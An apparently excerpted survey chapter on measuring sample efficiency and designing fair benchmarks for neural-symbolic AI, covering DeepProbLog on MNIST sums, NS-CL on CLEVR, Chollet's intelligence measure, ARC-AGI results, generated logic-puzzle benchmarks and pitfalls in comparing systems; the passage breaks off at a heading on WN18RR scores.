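
| Training images | One digit: plain | One digit: DeepProbLog | Two digits: plain | Two digits: DeepProbLog |
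|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 60.9 | 95.2 |
| 6,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 | 1.3 | 87.2 |
| 600 | 23.6 | 67.2 | 0.8 | 72.7 |

On one-digit sums, the rule makes a large difference when data are scarce but little difference when they are plentiful. Two-digit sums have 10,000 combinations of digits, and the plain network learned almost nothing from 1,500 examples. The 67.2% is less reliable than the other figures because it varied by 25 percentage points between runs.

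A common summary of such curves is the number of examples needed to reach a fixed score. DeepProbLog reached 92.2% on one-digit sums with 3,000 examples. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale, the plain network would need about 25,000, or eight times as many. To reach 78.3%, the plain network needed 3,000 examples and DeepProbLog about 840, a ratio of less than four. A claim that a method "needs eight times less data" therefore means little without the target score.

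The rule also helped when labels were wrong. When the developers replaced 60% of the 30,000 sums with random numbers, DeepProbLog still got 92.9% right, compared with 52.7% for the plain network. A few examples of the right kind can also help more than many ordinary ones. In a task with two coins, where the label showed only whether both had landed on the same side, the intended meanings of heads and tails were learned in 11% of runs. Ten examples that also included the side of one coin raised this to 92%.

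More recent comparisons with small networks have given similar results. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025), a neural-symbolic system adding three digits quickly passed 90% accuracy, while a plain network needed a quarter of the training data to do so. The paper concludes that such methods do best when the task is arithmetic or another known function. These are also the functions an engineer has the least need to learn.

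*Π-NeSy* (2025) describes a system based on possibility theory, an alternative to probability, and tests it with 2,500 training images. As the numbers get longer, the same images make fewer sums:

| Digits per number | Training sums | Correct sums | Implied accuracy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 625 | 86.3% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 312 | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| 15 | 83 | 39.3% | 96.9% |

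The last column assumes that misread digits cause all the errors. Its values hardly change, although the number of training sums falls to a fifteenth, so here the number of images predicts performance much better than the number of sums. A benchmark should report both numbers and whether anyone labelled the individual digits.

All these curves mix two kinds of learning, because the networks learn to read digits from the same examples. A benchmark designer can separate the two by keeping the rule the same and changing the pictures. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) does this by assigning the numbers 0 to 9 to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Any extra examples a system then needs are for learning to recognise the new pictures.

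### Questions about coloured objects

CLEVR is a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with questions such as "How many red cubes are there?" *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) presents NS-CL, a system that learned from images, questions and answers. For the question about cubes, it works as follows:

1. A detector finds the objects in the scene, and a network turns each into a list of numbers.
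2. A second network translates the question into a program: keep the red objects, keep the cubes, count what is left.
3. The system compares each object with learned representations of "red" and "cube".
4. A symbolic program executor carries out the steps and returns the number.

*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) reports that NS-CL answered 98.9% of test questions correctly after training on 10% of CLEVR, 14% ahead of every other system in the comparison. The original paper also reports a test of the concepts themselves, in which NS-CL classified object properties such as colour and shape with about 99% accuracy, so the high score did not come from a reasoning shortcut.

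The 10% figure doesn't count everything NS-CL was given. NS-CL trained on 5,000 of CLEVR's 70,000 images, but its object detector had already trained on 4,000 other CLEVR images with a box drawn around every object. Its designers also supplied the operations, such as filtering and counting, from which it builds programs. A competing model without the detector would have had to learn from the questions alone that a scene consists of separate objects.

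### Counting what a system already knew

Giving a system a rule is a way of giving it answers, and information theory puts a ceiling on how many. An arbitrary table that assigns one of 19 sums to each of 100 digit pairs takes up to

100 × log₂ 19 ≈ 425 bits

to specify. Each labelled pair supplies at most 4.25 bits, so someone who hands over the whole table has handed over the equivalent of 100 perfectly legible examples.

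This number is only an upper limit, because the addition table is far from arbitrary. In DeepProbLog's published program, the rule is `Z is X2 + Y2`, which has 12 characters, or 96 bits at eight bits per character. It is that short only because the programming language already includes addition. In a language without it, an engineer would have to write out how to add, so the amount of supplied knowledge depends on the language used to measure it.

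The number of training examples that one bit can replace also varies. The rule can replace at most 100 legible examples, yet the plain network needed roughly 22,000 more sums than DeepProbLog to reach 92%. It had to learn the table while learning to read the handwriting, and gradient descent extracts only a small part of the information in each label.

Pre-training also gives a model prior knowledge, but nobody can write that knowledge down in a line of code. Hitzler and colleagues note that large language models routinely train on more than a trillion tokens before anyone fine-tunes them on a few thousand examples. When such a model solves a puzzle after three demonstrations, it has learned from its pre-training data as well as from those three examples. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* compares two pre-trained vision-language models with its own system on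 pictures of several digits. The models received only a description of the task and the possible answers, while the system trained on labelled sums. The models' count of task examples would therefore be zero, although they had probably seen many written digits and sums in pre-training.

Neural-symbolic systems can also use pre-training. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (2026) tries several frozen, pre-trained image encoders in front of the rule for adding three digits. Both the encoder and the rule supply prior knowledge, so if we compared such a system with a network trained from scratch, we would attribute to the rule a reduction in training examples that is due to the encoder.

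### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, made this problem the centre of his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form:

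intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Chollet defines priors, experience and generalisation difficulty using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant information it then takes in. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing from the shortest program that fits the training examples.

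Priors and experience can be roughly measured as the fraction of the addition table's 100 entries that a learner was told or shown. An engineer gives the first learner all 100, so its priors are 1. The second starts with nothing and memorises all 100 examples, so its experience is 1. The third sees 20 and works out the other 80, so its priors and experience total 0.2. All three end up with the same skill, but if the difficulty is equal, the formula rates the third as five times as efficient as the others.

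The full formula has never been practical to apply. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, and the length depends on the programming language, as with the rule for addition. Nobody can measure the priors of a pre-trained model or a person. The ranking also depends on which tasks are included in the average, and the formula leaves out how much computation a system uses.

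A more practical objection is that users often want a system to have prior knowledge. A hospital that can give a system a correct medical guideline has no reason to prefer one that rediscovers the guideline from patient data. For such users, how much work the rules take to write matters more than how much of the solution they supply. Chollet's measure suits scientific study of how well a system learns, but even there its terms are more useful as a list of things to report than as inputs to a calculated score.

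### ARC-AGI and its three versions

Along with the proposal, Chollet published a benchmark called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Instead of computing the formula, it tries to hold the terms in the denominator fixed. The puzzles are meant to need only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few demonstrations, and the final test puzzles are secret.

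A puzzle in the first version consists of pairs of coloured input and output grids and one more input grid, and the solver has to produce the matching output with every cell correct. For example, the first pair might show a single red cell in the middle column becoming a fully red middle column, and the second a single blue cell in the left column becoming a fully blue left column. The rule "fill the cell's column with its colour" fits both pairs, while "fill the middle column" fits only the first. A new input with a green cell in the right column should therefore produce a fully green right column.

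| Version | Introduced | What the solver receives | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | A few pairs of grids and a test grid | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same | Harder puzzles, often with several interacting rules |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | A game with no stated rules or goal | The solver has to gather its own evidence by acting |

A study found that people without training can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 departs further from earlier versions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its input as a 64-by-64 grid of 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, without instructions or a list of objects.

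The ARC-AGI-3 score comes close to a direct measure of sample efficiency. It compares the number of actions an agent uses on each level with a human baseline, and an agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. About 500 members of the public took part. The number of actions represents what Chollet calls "experience", but the score includes no measure of priors.

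### How systems solved the earlier versions

The earliest approach was program search. The winner of a 2020 contest used brute force to combine hand-written grid operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Later systems used a neural network to guide the search, much as DreamCoder does. One of them, SOAR, fine-tunes a language model on its own attempts at writing programs and solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

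Another approach is test-time training, in which the network continues to learn when it is given the test puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the demonstrations of both the training and the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle has its own learned label, so the network can share concepts between puzzles while keeping their rules separate. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. CompressARC, another system that ARC Prize describes, trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data. It solved about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

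Vakde's 44% equals the results of two small recursive models from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model. Each applies its network repeatedly, revising a draft answer on each pass.

Large reasoning models produced the highest scores. OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize (2025) considers these reasoning systems as important an invention as language models. It identifies the main advance of 2025 as refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly checks and revises its answer. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was slower. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of its private puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle.

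### Scores and costs in late 2026

Within the following year, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry, Fields Model, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The entries run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot call the largest commercial models.

| System | Test | Score | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 44% | $0.67 in total |
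| Vakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-2 | 7% | – |
| Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | 91.25% | Contest hardware |
| Frieder's agents | ARC-AGI-2, contest leaderboard | 87.22% | Four L4 graphics cards, 12 hours |
| Frieder's agents | ARC-AGI-3, contest leaderboard | 75.56% | One RTX PRO 6000 card, 9 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's set-up | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 99.9% | $18,817 |

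The rows use different sets of puzzles, so small differences between rows mean nothing. Frieder's agents are from *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026).

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. Zeng and colleagues put the best verified score of a leading model at 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the same standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking for this set-up in December with 81.2%.

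The provider's own set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In this set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3% to 100%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 49.8% to 97.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model. A model can therefore score low in the standard set-up because it did not retain what it had learned, rather than because it failed to learn it.

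GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even after they learned to finish the games. People were still cheaper than the model. Participants received about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Whether these results show sample efficiency depends on what counts as a sample. Within a game, GPT-6 Astra learns from less experience than most people do, but its pre-training took far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Vakde considers the benchmark still unsolved as a test of data efficiency, excluding language models and systems that use large amounts of synthetic puzzles or built-in human knowledge. Scores are rising even among the remaining systems. According to Faisal, a network with 76 million parameters trained from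 scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas, so it may not settle the question of sample efficiency either.

### Were the winners neural-symbolic?

In 2025 Hitzler and colleagues listed ARC among the benchmarks that naturally suit neural-symbolic methods, because it tests the ability to combine concepts and generalise from very little data. The ARC results support this view only under the broad definition of neural-symbolic AI.

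Frieder's system fits that definition well. For ARC-AGI-2, independent copies of a language model write, run and revise programs that transform the grids. For ARC-AGI-3, the agents test guesses about a game with short series of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. A network proposes the rules, and a computer executes them exactly. But this design has nothing like the chain from concept extractor to hand-written background knowledge. Frieder also attributes the scores to many complementary choices, including compression of the 176-billion-parameter model, rather than to any single component.

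Zeng and colleagues provide the clearest sign that explicit rules help. Their system, Schema, has a model identify the objects in a game, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the official test and 95.35% with Schema. Better memory probably explains part of the gain, but OpenAI's two memory settings only tripled that model's score. The comparison still overstates Schema's advantage, because its developers reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger setting and kept the better result, and they had access to the public games while building the system.

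GPT-6 Astra is evidence on the other side, because it reached 99.9% without running any code and so did all its processing in the network. Yet its notes consisted of logical rules and a shorthand it had invented for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2". In Kautz's scheme, it belongs with the systems that take in and produce symbols but process them neurally, a group the strict definition excludes.

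Purely symbolic search is no longer competitive alone, but it is very cheap. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network that searches for the programs that best compress the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which the paper presents as better than either system alone. Combining a network with a symbolic search can help when they fail on different puzzles, even if the two are not closely integrated.

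### What to report

A claim about data efficiency needs four pieces of information.

The first is a learning curve, which shows the score at five or more training sizes spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples. Each size needs several random selections of examples, because the score from a small training set can depend on which examples were selected. To cover the second meaning of small data, a designer should draw a second curve that keeps the number of examples constant and reduces their variety, for example by leaving out more and more of the 100 digit pairs.

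Researchers can use the curve to find how many examples a system needs to reach a given score. They should choose at least two scores before the experiment and report the number of examples for each, since the saving in examples can double from one score to another. If a system never reaches a score, they should report "not reached" rather than extrapolate.

The other two items are the knowledge that people supplied and the pre-training. No common unit covers both, so a plain description is better than a formula:

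| System | Data for the task | Knowledge supplied | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, digit sums | 300 to 30,000 sums | A network design suited to images | None |
| DeepProbLog, digit sums | 300 to 30,000 sums | The same, the ten digits and the rule of addition | None |
| NS-CL, CLEVR | 5,000 images with questions | The operations for building programs | Detector: 4,000 images with boxes |
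| Vakde's transformer, ARC-AGI | About 1,000 puzzles | The layout of the grids | None |
| Frieder's agents, ARC-AGI-2 | A few demonstrations per puzzle | The procedure for writing and testing programs | A large language model |

The first two rows are the only pair that differs in a single respect, so only they show how much a rule helps. A similar comparison for a pre-trained model would have to run the same model on the same examples with and without the rule. It should also include an unfamiliar version of the task, such as addition with shuffled digits, because the model may have already learned the ordinary rule in pre-training.

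## Generating test problems of known difficulty

A fixed test set becomes less useful as more people use it. Once its questions and answers are online, they can end up in a language model's training data, and the model may then reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom tell whether this has happened.

Test sets also saturate. When several systems score close to 100%, the remaining errors barely separate them, and some of those errors come from flawed questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) audited 251 groups of short questions that most people could answer and discarded 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer.

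A test set can also contain unintended cues. Suppose the task is to decide whether all the conditions in a puzzle can hold together. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) points out that the ratio of conditions to the things they describe is often enough to predict the answer. A system could therefore score well by counting, without reasoning.

A generator, such as those in rsbench, is a program that produces new problems on demand. Newly generated problems cannot have leaked, although a model may have been trained on others from the same program. When one setting becomes too easy, the designer can choose a harder one. The designer can also give solvable and unsolvable puzzles the same number of conditions, so that a model cannot tell them apart by counting. To make this possible, the program has to compute the correct answers itself and let the designer independently set the difficulty,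 the mix of answers and the gap between training and test data.

### Random 3-SAT with 20 variables

Random 3-SAT is the classic example of a problem with adjustable difficulty. A formula consists of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", such as x₁ ∨ ¬x₅ ∨ x₉. The task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause, or show that none exist. For each clause, the generator picks three variables at random and negates each with probability 0.5.

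The example clause fails only if x₁ is false, x₅ is true and x₉ is false, so it rules out one-eighth of all assignments. With n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ,

a special case of a formula in *BeyondBench* (2025). Twenty variables have 1,048,576 possible assignments:

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions | Is the formula satisfiable? |
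|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 5,022 | Almost always |
| 60 | 3 | 348 | Almost always |
| 85 | 4.25 | 12 | Sometimes |
| 120 | 6 | 0.12 | At most 12% of the time |

In large formulas the change is abrupt. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), random formulas are easy to satisfy below about 4.27 clauses per variable and almost never satisfiable above it. The average number of solutions is a poor guide to this threshold because a few formulas with very many solutions keep the average above one until about 5.19 clauses per variable.

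Solving takes the most effort near the threshold. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) measured how many guesses a standard solver made on formulas with 75 variables, and the median peaked at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Most guesses lead to a solution when there are few clauses, and a wrong guess soon causes a contradiction when there are many. Near the threshold, the solver can assign values to many variables before it discovers that an early guess was wrong.

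The threshold is less sharp for small formulas. With 20 variables, chance can concentrate several clauses on the same few variables in one formula and spread them evenly in the next. A batch of formulas with 85 clauses therefore contains both satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones, and a solver has to label each. Such formulas are also too small to test search, because a computer can try all of the roughly one million assignments in a fraction of a second. RandCSPBench, the collection that *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* uses, covers 21 ratios of clauses to variables, from 3.0 to 5.0, and five sizes, from 16 to 256 variables. It has 400 test formulas for each combination, enough to measure accuracy to within about five percentage points.

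### Hard to solve or hard to learn

A formula can be hard to solve without being hard to learn from. NeSySy, the generator in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, produces random formulas together with data that satisfy them. A plain network that predicted the true-or-false outputs without seeing the formula did worst at about two clauses per variable. With fewer clauses, the formula hardly restricted the outputs, and with many more, it allowed so few combinations that the network could predict them easily.

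When only the final answer was labeled, DeepProbLog beat a plain network at intermediate ratios and performed about the same at other ratios. A designer who chose a ratio only because it makes problems hard for solvers could miss the range where knowing the rule helps.

How NeSySy handles generated data that break the formula also affects difficulty. It can either discard them or change them as little as possible to fit. In one comparison, a network scored 91% on data produced by discarding and 71% on data produced by repairing, because the repaired outputs were more varied.

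### One setting at a time

Suppose a system learns to read images of 20 handwritten bits from labels indicating whether the bits satisfy a known formula with 40 clauses. Random bits satisfy the formula about once in 209 attempts, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 99.5% of the time. The generator should therefore use a solver to produce enough satisfying examples to make up half the data.

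The designer can then vary the task in four separate ways:

| Setting | Levels | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses per variable | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Keep the two labels equally common |
| Label noise | Reverse 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of training labels | Keep the test labels correct |
| Image noise | No blur, or one of three strengths | Also test with the correct bits supplied |
| Held-out structure | Withhold 0, 1, 2 or 3 combinations from training, such as a 1 in both of the first two images | Score the withheld combinations separately |

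Testing every combination of levels would take 4⁴ = 256 versions. Changing one setting at a time from a common starting point takes only 13 and lets the designer trace any drop in accuracy to the setting that changed. A few versions should still combine two settings, since blurred images and wrong labels may lower accuracy more together than their separate effects suggest.

Different systems are sensitive to different settings. *V-LoL* (2023), a collection of visual logic tasks, included label noise as a separate challenge. The noise severely reduced the performance of systems that combined a vision network with inductive logic programming, which looks for rules that fit the data perfectly, and some of their runs failed.

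Structure held out from training needs its own setting because new problems from the same generator resemble the training data. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system that solved 93.2% of new zebra puzzles from its training generator, but 64.7% of those in an independent collection with different categories and formatting.

A problem with more clauses can be harder because it requires longer reasoning or because it contains more irrelevant clauses. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) varies the clauses that determine the answer separately from the irrelevant ones, so researchers can tell which source of difficulty causes a model to fail.

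### Four generated benchmarks

ClassicLogic, which Shahid and Rothe released in July 2026, generates Sudoku and three related number puzzles with handwritten digits. The generator removes clues from a solved grid one at a time. It accepts a removal only if the puzzle still has exactly one solution and a solver restricted to strategies up to the chosen difficulty level can find that solution. To check the levels, Shahid and Rothe gave 99 Sudokus to an independent solver that used none of these strategies. The solver averaged 2.1 milliseconds on easy puzzles, 15.8 on moderate ones and 75.6 on hard ones, so for Sudoku the levels reflect more than the designers' own idea of difficulty.

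After training on easy and moderate puzzles, SATNet and two other neural-symbolic designs solved fewer than 25% of hard ones. Shahid and Rothe conclude that the systems cannot combine known strategies into new ones. Misread digits may also have contributed to the failures, because even the best of the three read only 86.8% of Sudoku digits correctly in a related test.

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generates zebra puzzles by a similar method. The program fills in a random solution, lists every clue that is true of it, and removes clues as long as the solution stays unique. One measure of a puzzle's difficulty is the number of possible arrangements, which is (N!)ᴹ for N houses and M features, or about eight million for four houses with five features. The second is how often the solver Z3 runs into a contradiction and has to backtrack. Most models struggled above about ten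 million arrangements or 20 contradictions.

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns formulas into stories. A language model links each variable to a statement such as "Alice performs in jazz" and writes each clause as a condition. The model being tested must decide whether all the conditions can hold together. The puzzles average 35.8 variables and 20.6 clauses, a ratio of clauses to variables far below the 3-SAT threshold, so the "hard" puzzles are longer, not near the threshold.

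SATBench also shows that accuracy on yes-or-no answers can be misleading. On hard puzzles, GPT-4o mini was right about 89.3% of the solvable ones and 13.2% of the unsolvable ones, because it nearly always answered "solvable". Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified 83.0% of solvable puzzles, but its reasoning contained a valid solution for only 46.1%. That 46.1% may be too low, because another language model judged the reasoning and sometimes overlooked parts of a solution. A benchmark can avoid this problem by requiring models to give the truth values, which a program can check exactly.

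*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether a model can find a rule from examples. A language model writes each rule as a program f, along with a program g that reverses it. The generator keeps the task only if g(f(x)) = x for every input. One rule moves the item at position i in a list of 14 to position 3i, wrapping around to the start when 3i passes the end.

Ma and colleagues prove that this check guarantees a unique solution, but only in the sense that the rule gives one output for each input. The examples may still fit another rule that gives a different answer. Requiring a reverse program also excludes many ordinary rules, including addition, since 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same sum. A more complex format does not guarantee a harder task either. Models did better on three-dimensional tasks than on two-dimensional ones, apparently because the model that wrote the three-dimensional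 tasks gave them simpler logic.

| Benchmark | What sets the difficulty | Best score in its paper |
|---|---|---|
| ClassicLogic | Strategies needed | Under 25% on hard puzzles |
| ZebraLogic | Numbers of houses and features | 81.0% (o1) |
| SATBench | Number of clauses | 89.4% (o4-mini) |
| A2RBench | Rule, dimensions and type of input | 40.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

These scores all come from models released before 2026. SATBench's easy class was already close to saturation in 2025, when o4-mini scored 97.6%. The original ZebraLogic sizes are probably close to saturation now, since openly available models from 2026 solve most zebra puzzles in their written reasoning. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) uses a new collection, ZebraExtreme, which contains only larger puzzles. A2RBench was far from saturated with models from 2025. On one subset, people scored 68.5% and the best model scored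 39.8%, but that gap doesn't show how models from late 2026 would compare with people.

### Renaming the symbols

A2RBench includes a direct test of whether a model depends on familiar symbols. It replaces every symbol consistently, for instance "0" with "a" and "1" with "b", and leaves the rule unchanged, much like the shuffled digits in Fujisawa and Kanai's proposal. The score is the loss in accuracy:

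loss = accuracy with the original symbols − accuracy after renaming.

| Model | Original symbols | Renamed symbols | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 23.6% | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3% | 34.8% | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2% | 32.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.5% | 28.5% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Ma and colleagues calculated the losses before rounding.) A small loss is a good sign only if the model could already do the task. Qwen3-8B had solved no problems to begin with, so its loss was zero.

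### When the ranking reverses

GPT-5 led all 14 models with the original symbols and came fourth after the renaming. Maarten Stol of the company BrainCreators and VU Amsterdam argued more generally for generators that combine phase transitions like the one in 3-SAT with label noise and unfamiliar data, at a November 2025 Dagstuhl seminar documented by Thanapalasingam and colleagues. Researchers can adjust these factors to find where the ranking of the leading systems reverses and use that to explain the systems' performance.

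In another reversal, from SATBench, o4-mini beat DeepSeek-R1 on hard solvable puzzles (91.1% to 71.4%) but lost on hard unsolvable ones (65.0% to 83.6%). Their averages, 78.0% and 77.5%, don't show this difference. The evidence of such reversals for neural-symbolic methods is weaker so far. In NeSySy's tests, adding the rule-enforcing layer CCN+ to a network raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points with 80 training examples and lowered it by 1.3 points with 16,000, but these changes are only about one and two standard errors from zero, respectively.

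Stol also criticised machine learning benchmarks for poor construct validity, meaning that they often do not measure the ability researchers claim to measure. Researchers test a system on a narrow task and then take its score as proof of a broad ability or inability. Lin and colleagues, for instance, took current models' decline on large zebra puzzles as a sign of inherent limits in their reasoning. The results support a narrower claim about how well those models searched through many arrangements.

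A generator lets researchers test whether a score measures rule-following. If it does, the score should fall when the rule requires more steps but stay the same when only the names or the order of the conditions change. GPT-5's score of 41.3% fails this test because part of that score depended on familiar symbols.

### Right every time

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, tests this kind of stability on tasks that most people find easy. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in each family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout.

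Each model answers every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. It has 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but its score for the family is 5/15, or 33%.

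The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The table includes some of the newest models:

| Model | Single tries | All 16 tries in a family | All 16, arithmetic and symbol tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% |
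| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% |

Nearly every model now scores 100% on solving at least one question in a family, so this measure is useless for comparison. Single-try scores are also nearly saturated for the leading models, but the strict measure still separates them.

GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly on 97.8% of tries. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get all 16 tries right on about 70% of questions (0.978¹⁶). It did so on 92.4% because its errors fall mostly on a few questions that it gets wrong on every attempt. Repeating a question can reveal occasional errors, but finding a consistent error in a task the model otherwise seems to have mastered requires variants of the question.

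A rule applies to every variant of a problem in the same way, so tests of rule-following should count a family of variants as solved only if every answer is correct. For MNIST addition, a family could consist of 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, each in two different handwritings. An ordinary trained classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating a question would add nothing. For language models, the designer also has to fix the reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on arithmetic and symbol tasks was 97.5% at high effort and 55.1% at low effort.

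A model that fails a variant may still know the rule. Visual misperception caused about 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped little with those. In another 8%, the model overlooked what the question said and either answered a well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. The perception errors call for a better concept extractor, while the others suggest that the model relied on memory.

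Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. People's individual answers were correct 90.8% of the time, but nobody tested them on all the variants, so their consistency is unknown.

### What puzzles can show about practice

The obvious objection to all these generators is that people rarely need a computer to solve zebra puzzles. A system could solve 3-SAT problems generated at every setting and still be useless in a hospital. The organisers of the November seminar complain that the field's synthetic tasks do not capture the complexity of real problems.

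Stol replies that synthetic data should help researchers analyse what makes real data hard, not replace real data. If a driving system makes mistakes on dashcam videos, the cause could be glare, wrong labels or a missing rule. The videos contain all of these at once, and an engineer cannot easily remove one and keep the others. With a generator, the engineer can vary each one separately and see which ones the system handles poorly.

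The reply is convincing only if the generated difficulties resemble the real ones. Reversing random labels, for example, poorly imitates annotators who consistently overlook distant pedestrians. A designer should first study the real data by having a second person relabel a sample and listing which combinations of concepts are missing. The generator can then reproduce the same kinds and amounts of difficulty. If the system does well on the generated data but still fails on the road, the real videos contain some difficulty that the generator does not reproduce.

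## Comparing systems fairly

A paper on a new system usually includes a table in which that system beats older ones. The gap may come from the new method, but it can also come from the choice of task, the rules each system received, weak competitors or a different way of computing the score.

### Favourable tasks, unequal rules and weak competitors

Researchers often test a new system on a task they designed for it. Manhaeve and colleagues call this understandable and legitimate, since such a task shows what is new about the system. But the task is a poor basis for comparison, because the developers of the other systems did not have it in mind. Delvecchio and colleagues consider such tasks unsuitable for comparing methods at all.

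Researchers can also give two systems different rules for the same data. For long MNIST sums, some supply a program that treats each number as a whole, while others supply one that does column addition with a carry. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, point out that the second program compiles into a much smaller circuit, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Unequal tuning also makes results harder to compare, and it may explain why DPNL did so much better than DeepProbLog on leaf images although both compute the same probability.

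A system can beat every other neural-symbolic system and still lose to an ordinary network. Delvecchio and colleagues compared seven neural-symbolic systems from 2022 to 2024 with purely neural competitors of the time:

| Task | Neural-symbolic score | Difference from neural competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relations in a document | 77.9% | +10.8 |
| Checking factual claims | 70.3% | −20.0 |
| Spotting fake posts with pictures | 84.4 (F1) | −3.7 |
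| Common sense about time, multiple choice | 69.0 (F1) | −10.5 |
| Common sense about time, dialogues | 71.5% | +6.5 |
| Writing replies in a dialogue | 10.6 (BLEU, overlap with a reference text) | −9.4 |
| Answering questions about 3D scenes | 67.0% | −10.5 |

Five of the seven neural-symbolic systems lost to their competitors, and one of the two wins does not count. That win, on dialogues about time, compares a score based on the neural-symbolic system's top two answers with GPT-3.5's ordinary accuracy. Some of the losses also reflect differences in data and networks, not just the effect of the logic. The fact-checking system had only a small training set, and the competitor on fake posts probably gained from more advanced vision models.

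### Conflicting scores on WN18RR

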